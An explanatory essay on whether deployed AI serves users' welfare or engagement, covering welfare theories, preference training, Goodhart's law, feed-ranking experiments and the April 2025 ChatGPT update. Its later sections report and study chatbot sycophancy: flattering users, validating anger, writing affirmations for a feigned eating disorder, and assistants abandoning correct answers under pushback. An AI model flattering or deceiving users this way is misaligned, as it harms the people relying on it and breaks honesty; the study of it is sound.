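# Can deployed AI be made to serve human welfare rather than engagement or dependence?

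## What it means for an AI system to serve its users

An AI system serves its users to the extent that it makes their lives go better over time. Philosophers call how well a life goes for the person living it *welfare* or *well-being*. Most AI systems people use every day learn from signals that arrive within seconds. The software that ranks a social media feed records which posts a person opens and how long they look. The company behind a chatbot shows people two replies to the same message, asks which is better, and adjusts the model to produce more replies like the preferred one. The benefits people hope for often take much longer to appear. A student wants to be able to do algebra by the summer, and a lonely person wants to have friends next year. A system can get very good signals without improving its users' welfare.

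Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, trace the problem to the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable *proxy* (a measurable stand-in) for what will benefit them later. The assumption is sound for much everyday use. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to offer an optional chatbot mode trained for long-term well-being, but they grant that quick judgements work well where success is visible at once, as when a piece of code runs. They worry about relationships, moral choices and long-term goals, where the answer people would like to hear is often not the one that would help them.

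### Clicks, ratings, second thoughts and what is good for a person

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother and opens a chatbot at midnight to talk it over. She stays for an hour and comes back the next night, and the usage log records both visits. When a reply blames her brother, she presses the thumbs-up button. A week later, when she is rested and has heard his side, she may wish the replies had made her think about what he meant. Whether the conversation was good for her depends on what happens between her and her brother afterwards. Even then she may misjudge whether it helped, because she never finds out how a different conversation would have gone.

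Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, names most of these. Clicks and return visits show *revealed preferences*, the wants that an observer infers from behaviour. They have advantages as a target because the data exist and a system can respond to them at once. But different wants can fit the same behaviour. The woman may have stayed because the talk helped, or because she could not sleep. People also choose things that harm them because they do not know the effects, are addicted, or care far too little about the future. Those who have had little also learn to ask for less than they otherwise would.

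A rating, unlike a click, asks for a judgement, so someone can mark down a video they could not stop watching. But they make that judgement on the spot, with whatever they know and feel at the time. What they would endorse on reflection is closer to what Gabriel calls an *informed preference*, the thing a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Logs don't record informed preferences, so somebody has to infer them by correcting the preferences people actually show, and others can dispute those corrections. Satisfying informed preferences can still cause harm, because even a fully informed person can want something bad for them.

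Optimizing for welfare instead of clicks is closer to what matters, but welfare is harder to measure, and whoever measures it has more room to impose their own views. That risk is the best reason for treating users as the judges of their own good. Denton and colleagues want training to look further ahead, but they concede that there are many standards of well-being and that these depend on culture. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the balance between short-term wishes and long-term well-being among the most important open questions in assistant design.

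### Three accounts of welfare

What is good for a person is itself in dispute. The usual division into three theories comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a wider map. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. For desire theorists it goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. (*Positive Alignment* (2026), which applies these theories to AI, adds a fourth, perfectionism, on which the good life consists in the excellent exercise of human capacities.)

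The three camps can disagree about the same chatbot. Take a lonely man who talks every evening, with great pleasure, to a *companion chatbot*, a program that people use as a friend or partner. A hedonist counts those evenings in its favour, and objects only if they deprive him of more pleasure elsewhere or later. A desire theorist would say the man got what he wanted if he wanted pleasant conversation, but perhaps not if he wanted somebody to care about him, since he may have only the impression that somebody does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry makes the same point with Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give a person who wants to write a great novel only the perfect illusion of writing one. An objective list theorist whose list includes friendship will probably say that the man lacks it, however content he is.

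Parfit illustrated a difficulty for desire theories with an imagined free drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning. A theory that simply adds up satisfied desires has to count each dose as a gain, whereas one that gives priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life does not, because hardly anyone wants to be an addict. Counting return visits as benefits is a crude version of the adding-up theory, and it makes the same mistake when a product has created the want that it satisfies.

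Critics call objective lists elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want it nor like it. But the list can include autonomy, and a theory of what is good for people doesn't give anyone the right to force it on them. Someone can believe friendship is good for everybody and still object to a company that steers its customers towards it. In practice, the theories often agree. Recovery from depression, for example, feels better, is what the patient wants, and belongs on any sensible list. Anderson and colleagues therefore do not choose between the theories, and define well-being by a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes.

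### How preference training works

*Preference training* turns people's choices between replies into a number that a computer can maximise. In the usual procedure, as *RewardBench* (2024) describes it, a labeller sees two replies to the same message and records a win, a loss or a tie, or marks on a scale how much better one of them is. The developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that gives every reply a single score, r. The rule that links scores to choices goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and recent work such as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still starts from it:

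P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two replies have the same score, the rule predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one reply leads by 1 point, the rule predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2 points, about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

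In the last step, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn high scores, usually with a limit on how much it may change. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut that uses the comparisons to adjust the chatbot without a separate reward model. This shortcut relies on the same rule, so the data limit it in the same way.

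Each record in those data contains a message, some replies and a labeller's choice, but nothing about what happened afterwards. If two replies look equally good to labellers, they will get the same fitted score, even if one leads to a reconciliation and the other to years of silence. Labellers can think ahead, and one who expects blunt advice to do more good may choose it, in which case r includes that forecast. Developers can also tell labellers what to look for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that training for helpfulness and harmlessness already moves the target from bare preference towards a standard of good assistance. Better instructions may well improve labellers' forecasts, but nobody checks those forecasts against what happened.

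In an invented example, a developer randomly assigns people with personal problems to one of two styles of reply. Style A is warm and agrees with them, while style B is friendly but asks awkward questions. Users rate A at 4.6 out of 5 on average and B at 4.3. A month later, 30% of A's users and 45% of B's have made progress on their problem. If the average ratings are used as the scores r, the rule predicts that people shown both styles choose A with probability σ(0.3), about 57%, and training shifts the chatbot towards A. Choosing the style by users' progress would favour B, but the calculation uses only the ratings.

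### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* holds that a proxy tracks its target less well once somebody optimises it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traces the modern wording to Hoskin in 1996 and the main ideas to Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975. The proxy need not be bad at first, as a third invented style shows. Style C's replies are curt and miss the point. Users rate it 2.0, and 10% make progress. Ratings across the three styles are now informative, because the worst-rated style also helps least.

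In this example, the chatbot starts by using each style a third of the time. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) sets out the standard solution, in which training multiplies each reply's share by e^(βr), where r is the reply's rating and β is how strongly training favours high scores. The invented numbers give the following results.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of A / B / C | Average rating | Users who make progress |
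|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 3.63 | 28% |
| 1 | 55% / 41% / 4% | 4.37 | 35% |
| 10 | 95% / 5% / 0% | 4.59 | 31% |

Mild training nearly eliminates C, which makes users better off. After that, the only way to raise the rating is to replace B with A, so further training raises the rating but reduces progress.

Experiments with real models have produced the same curve. The 2022 work replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and trained chatbots against an imperfect copy of it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts that the gold score rose at first as the chatbot moved away from its starting point, then declined. The paper's own result is that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K measures how far the chatbot may move and M is the number of comparisons.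 Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the number of comparisons by only about 40%.

The gold standard in both sets of experiments is itself a model of preferences, though. The experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the choices it imitates. Collecting more comparisons narrows that gap, but not the one between people's choices and their welfare. In the invented example, a perfect record of every user's rating would still favour style A. Finding out how often real chatbots behave like style A would require trials that follow people for weeks.

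### Reliance and dependence

Usage figures are also hard to interpret because people return both to things that help them and to things they cannot leave alone. *Reliance* means using a system for a task or a decision. *Dependence* is reliance that persists or grows without benefiting the person, or that leaves them less able to do without the system. A shopkeeper who has never wanted to learn programming, and who asks a chatbot every month for a small program to sort her invoices, relies on it and loses nothing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude chatbot should behave, uses a similar example and says that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A student on a programming course who makes the same request every week probably would not endorse relying on the chatbot in this way.

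Heavy use alone does not show that someone is dependent on a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, does not count heavy use for coding or sessions of more than a hundred messages as dependency without some other sign of it, and it treats affection for a chatbot separately. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy, and they record harm separately. They examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and found at least one behaviour associated with overreliance in 63.2% of them and visible harm in 10.5%. Volunteers may differ from other users, and a transcript shows only the harm that comes up in conversation, so neither figure is a rate for companion users in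 general. Still, signs of overreliance seem to be much more common than harm.

Researchers also use the word "dependence" in different senses. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, applies it to any routine use of a tool that people find useful, and does not treat it as a problem in itself. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who use chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but as a group those 74 did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, many of which borrow from research on addiction. Participants described constant use, a wish to save effort, handing tasks over, and a feeling that their own abilities were fading. Researchers can test directly whether abilities have faded by taking the system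 away and seeing what people can still do.

### Three questions for every case

To judge whether a deployed system serves its users, one has to know three things about it.

- **What did the developers optimise?** This means the quantity that training or ranking in fact pushed up, such as clicks, ratings or time spent. It may differ from what the company announces.
- **What outcome did they intend?** For a tutor it might be that pupils can solve problems alone, for a therapy chatbot that patients recover. General-purpose chatbots are harder, because each user brings a different purpose.
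- **What did anyone measure afterwards?** Anderson and colleagues observe that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it.

Answering the last question usually requires a comparison as well as a follow-up. People who feel worse may seek out a chatbot more often, so a link between heavy use and low mood does not show which caused which. A *randomised trial* addresses this by assigning people by chance to different systems, or to none. The choice of measure also matters, and it depends on the disputed question of what welfare is. The WHO-5, a common questionnaire, has five questions about how a person has felt over the past two weeks. It comes close to measuring welfare as a hedonist understands it, but it would not detect that a student who feels fine has learned nothing.

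## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

The ranked social media feed was arguably the first AI system to reach billions of people. There are far more posts than anyone could read, so a model decides their order, and the companies that run feeds have always been able to count the taps, comments and shares that follow and try to increase them. Researchers have also had longer to study feeds than chatbots. They have asked users whether they wanted the posts that the ranking showed them, and they have changed the ranking for thousands of randomly chosen people and tracked them for months.

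### How a ranking model scores a post

For each person and each post, the model predicts how likely the person is to do several things, such as click, comment or share. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w(click) × P(click) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share)

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. The model learns from past behaviour how likely a user is to take each action, but the company decides how much each action counts towards the score.

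Twitter, now called X, published its ranking formula in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University described as a first for a major platform. CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, reported how Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, interpreted the formula's weights. By his reading, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as much as 75 retweets.

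Suppose those weights are used to rank two posts in someone's feed. The first is a friend's holiday photo, with a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.38. The second is an insulting remark about a politician, with a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 5% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.025 + 0.01 + 1.35, or about 1.39. The insult ranks higher, although the person is four times as likely to like the photo, because a reply adds far more to the score than a like does, and an angry reply adds as much as a grateful one.

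X has since replaced the model that makes the predictions. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that on January 20, 2026, the company released new ranking code built on the same kind of model as its chatbot Grok. The final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements, according to X's documentation.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to choose better weights for ranking posts in its News Feed. Ranking already used the number of people who reacted to, commented on or shared a post. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced that it would also favour posts that started conversations between people. His reason was that Facebook existed to build relationships.

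Facebook also had a commercial reason. Metz, reporting for CNN Business on internal documents, describes charts from late 2017 showing that users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. That December, Facebook drew up a plan for a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The metric gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and accounted for how the people involved knew each other.

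MSI was a sensible proxy, because a comment from a cousin is better evidence of a relationship than a click on a news video, but comments are easy to provoke. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was going viral. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), who investigated the change for the *Wall Street Journal*, report that his example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care got little attention.

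Facebook's own staff reported similar problems. In internal memos quoted by the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade body, they warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, a summary of the *Journal*'s reporting, company researchers wrote in 2019 that political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India had told them the news feed change forced the parties to be more negative on Facebook. The article also says that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, worried that fixes might reduce engagement.

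Facebook eventually changed some weights. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes internal research from 2018 which found that posts with many angry-face reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Lowering the reaction's weight limited the spread of such posts, and users said in surveys that they disliked finding angry faces on their own posts. Facebook later cut the weight to zero.

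Facebook defended the change in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, saying it wanted to improve people's experience by favouring posts that inspire interaction. Its spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that political divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. His point about cause and effect is fair, and publishers and political parties had reasons to blame the algorithm. The leaked documents are good evidence of what spread on Facebook after 2018, but they do not show whether users grew closer to their friends and family, which was the goal.

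This episode differs from the invented chatbot example of Goodhart's law, in which only the developer tried to raise the rating. Publishers and politicians can work out what a feed favours and write for it, so changing the ranking weights changes the posts as well as their order.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

A company that cared only about its users' happiness could still misjudge what they want from what they consume. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right.

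Kleinberg and his co-authors model each user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if it appeals, moves straight on to the next one. The reflective self thinks ahead, but takes control only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

A simplified example shows how a feed can keep users longer but leave them worse off. After each item, feed A has a 0.5 chance of holding the user for another, so a visit lasts 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 items on average. Each item is worth +1 to the reflective self, for a total of +2. Feed B has a 0.9 chance, so a visit lasts 10 items on average, but each is worth −0.2, for a total of −2. A company that compares the length of visits will choose B, even though its users would be better off with A.

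Feed B only works on someone who does not see the loss coming, because a person who did would never open it. In the full model the reflective self does see it coming. Let q be the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more, and p the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. An item is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. At first the user gains v − W per item. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may carry on, and each further item costs W. On average:

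items per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value of visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the second figure is negative, the user stays away. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give these results as the feed gets harder to put down:

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
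| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (a visit would last 11) | 0 (a visit would be worth −5) |

As p rises, visits get longer until, just past 0.8, the user deletes the app. The company sees engagement rise and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in a case like this, where only p varies, the feed that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

If p goes back to 0 and q rises to 0.8, so that the posts keep the reflective self interested for longer, visits again last 5 items, but each is worth 10 instead of the 1 shown in the table. The company's log would show the same average visit length in both cases.

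In the model, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best feed available if few items hook the impulsive self and all items are about equally valuable. Even without impulse, maximising engagement can serve users badly, because people will spend longer on a series of instructional videos than on one short video that would have answered their question. To find out which kind of feed it has, a company could survey people after their visits. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably good but hard to put down. The company could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed.

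This result is theoretical, and it depends partly on the decision to measure a person's welfare by the reflective self's preferences alone. A hedonist would also count the impulsive self's enjoyment of the chips. The model also suggests that better incentives may not solve the problem, because its platform earns nothing from engagement and maximises it only because it assumes that what users do shows what they want.

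### Asking Twitter's users what they wanted

Researchers can ask real users whether they want what an engagement ranking selects. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said of each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

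Participants preferred the ranked tweets to the most recent ones by only 0.06 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the usual spread of answers. For political tweets, they rated Twitter's selection 0.18 SD lower than the most recent ones. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site.

The ranked tweets were also angrier (by 0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 SD). Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier. The comparison tweets came from accounts the readers followed, so their choice of accounts doesn't fully explain the hostility.

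Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative timeline by picking, from each person's roughly twenty tweets, the ten that the person most wanted to see. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the timeline no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side than Twitter's did. Ranking by what users ask for may therefore be better for them than ranking by what they click on, but still not be good for a country's politics.

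The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions about each tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. They gave their judgements seconds after reading a tweet, so these have the same weaknesses as the ratings used in chatbot training. Milli and colleagues measured what people wanted to see, but did not follow them to find out whether seeing it benefited them.

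### Experiments that re-ranked real feeds

Researchers have also changed what people see in their feeds and followed them over time. In early experiments run with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, they removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, or put posts in chronological order. None of these changes affected political polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and also describes an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues (2026), who switched X users between the ranked and chronological feeds. The results for engagement and political opinions were mixed, and how much people disliked the other side did not change.

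A browser extension lets researchers try rankings that no platform offers. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used an extension to move polarizing posts down X users' feeds for ten days. Users' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about 2 points on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Stray and colleagues extended the method to five new ranking algorithms, three chosen from a competition they ran and two of their own. The first moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The second also moved down insults and outrage. The third showed political posts that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced posts on public affairs with ones that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied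 politics.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 9,386 American adults to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' usual order. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election and covered Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The table gives the average effect of the five rankings together.

| Outcome | Change compared with the usual feed |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between the parties | −0.027 SD |
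| Gap between ratings of own party and other party | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Trust in people generally | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence | no significant change |

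The fall in hostility is tiny, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. It looks more useful against the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap between the party ratings has grown by about 0.6 points a year. The new rankings reversed roughly two and a half years of that growth. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, because the team tested ten main outcomes and hostility passed only the usual 5% threshold. Piccardi and colleagues also found a small fall in hostility, which makes a fluke less likely. The two rankings that reduced hostility most, each by a little over 0.04 SD, were the one that also moved down outrage and, surprisingly, the one that simply added news.

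Daily use changed only slightly. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The team announced the results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which is true of X but not quite of the other two. The increase on X matters because it means that a less divisive ranking could have kept people there longer than X's usual one did.

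But the users' experience got slightly worse. The decline came mostly from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes, perhaps because people dislike bad news and unwelcome opinions, or because these posts pushed out others that they valued. The ranking that moved outrage down the feed reduced hostility without any significant decline in experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

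None of the rankings made a detectable difference to well-being, although the trial's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists mental health first among the main outcomes. This is not very surprising, because four of the five rankings targeted polarization. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people read social media on their phones, and it could not change what publishers chose to write. A platform that changed its ranking for everyone might see larger effects. So far, the experiments have shown that a different ranking can make users slightly less hostile to their political opponents, but not that it improves users' well-being.

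### Scrolling as evidence of benefit

People who keep scrolling could put the phone down, so economists would usually infer that they value the feed more than whatever else they might be doing. A company that overrides that choice replaces the user's judgment about how to spend their time with its own.

Some of the evidence supports this argument. Twitter's users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, people had slightly worse experiences when researchers chose posts that were meant to be good for them. Critics have also blamed algorithms for choices that users made themselves. Many suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extreme political channels, but later studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

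In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, while the impulsive self has much more influence over how long the visit lasts. If this is right, coming back the next day is better evidence of benefit than staying for another hour. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used this principle to design a recommendation system that learns from when users return. But notifications and habit also bring people back, and the two-selves model leaves out how using an addictive product changes what a person wants later.

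Taking the feed away is a more direct test. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt (2016) and by Allcott and colleagues (2022) in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy than before, and some were happier. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people benefit in proportion to the time they spend scrolling. They are not conclusive, because someone can be just as happy without social media and still miss news of old friends.

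Those who want to respect users' choices could also offer them better choices. On Facebook, a person can press "Show more" or "Show less" on a post, which temporarily raises or lowers the score of that post and similar ones, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a more ambitious experimental system in which people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. But platforms observe far more clicks than deliberate requests, so clicks still dominate the ranking.

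### Courts and regulators

Courts and regulators have begun to treat feed design as a possible harm. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. It was the first jury to treat social media apps as defective products, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The trial judge let the verdict stand, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and both companies had appealed by mid-July. In February, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay break the EU's Digital Services Act. Its demands include changes to the recommendation system, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. Duffy's *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European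 law, EU Commission finds* (2026) reports that the Commission reached a similar view of Facebook and Instagram in July. On November 6, the Commission issued another preliminary finding, that TikTok had done too little about "rabbit holes" of harmful content in its main feed. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) welcomes that finding but wants binding design rules for the whole industry. Meta disputes the July finding, and TikTok called the February one "entirely meritless". Final decisions against the companies could bring fines of up to 6% of their global revenue.

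## The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Companies that run feeds learn mostly from clicks. OpenAI could also learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave ChatGPT's replies. In April 2025, it used those ratings as an extra training signal for GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and had started withdrawing it by Monday.

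The new version showed *sycophancy*, meaning agreement, praise or endorsement that the facts do not justify. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

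### What changed in training

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal replies, then uses reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. According to OpenAI, the signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends heavily on how much weight each signal gets, just as a feed's ranking depends on the weights in its formula.

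Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes score the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the votes count half as much as the main signal, the honest reply wins by 1.25 to 1.05. If they count 1.5 times as much, the flattering reply wins by 1.95 to 1.75, even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher.

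OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, better use of memory from past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

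The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders cannot check how much the votes contributed. Still, the second account was unusually detailed. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users, along with replies on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Finally, the company ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their votes, preferences and usage with those of other users.

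The new model generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Managers gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the model, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

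The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. People who give flattery a thumbs-up when their votes train the model will probably do the same when their votes decide whether to release it. A larger test would have measured their approval more precisely, making OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

After the release, staff watched usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' feedback had helped cause the problem, but complaints from people who had time to think about the replies also helped expose it.

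### How approval becomes sycophancy

Researchers had described the mechanism before 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all long superseded. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument or a poem more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

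To find out whether human raters encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs. This match was one of the strongest predictors of their choices, although no single feature shifted the odds by much. Raters also favoured truthful replies. The reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on these comparisons, scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's error usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored below it almost half the time.

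A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. Take a user who states a false belief. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies earn one score and all correcting replies another. The training rule that multiplies each reply's share by e^(βr) then gives:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

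Here the gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and β is again how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time. The reward model turns that into a gap of about 0.41, so each unit of β multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5. A model that agrees with the false belief in 20% of its replies before training would change as follows:

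| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if 60% of raters prefer it | Agreement if 60% of raters prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on whether raters prefer agreement or correction. In general, agreement rises exactly when agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with high scores. Strong training also gives heavy weight to the highest scores, so a few flattering replies with exceptionally high scores can make the model more sycophantic even where corrections score better on average.

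Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken opinion, and used the models to score 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest, as the theory predicts.

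Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, but it applies to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, which lets users rate replies to their own messages. If a woman writes about a quarrel with her brother, a paid rater who has never met him may notice that the reply is unfair to him, but she is less likely to mark it down for that.

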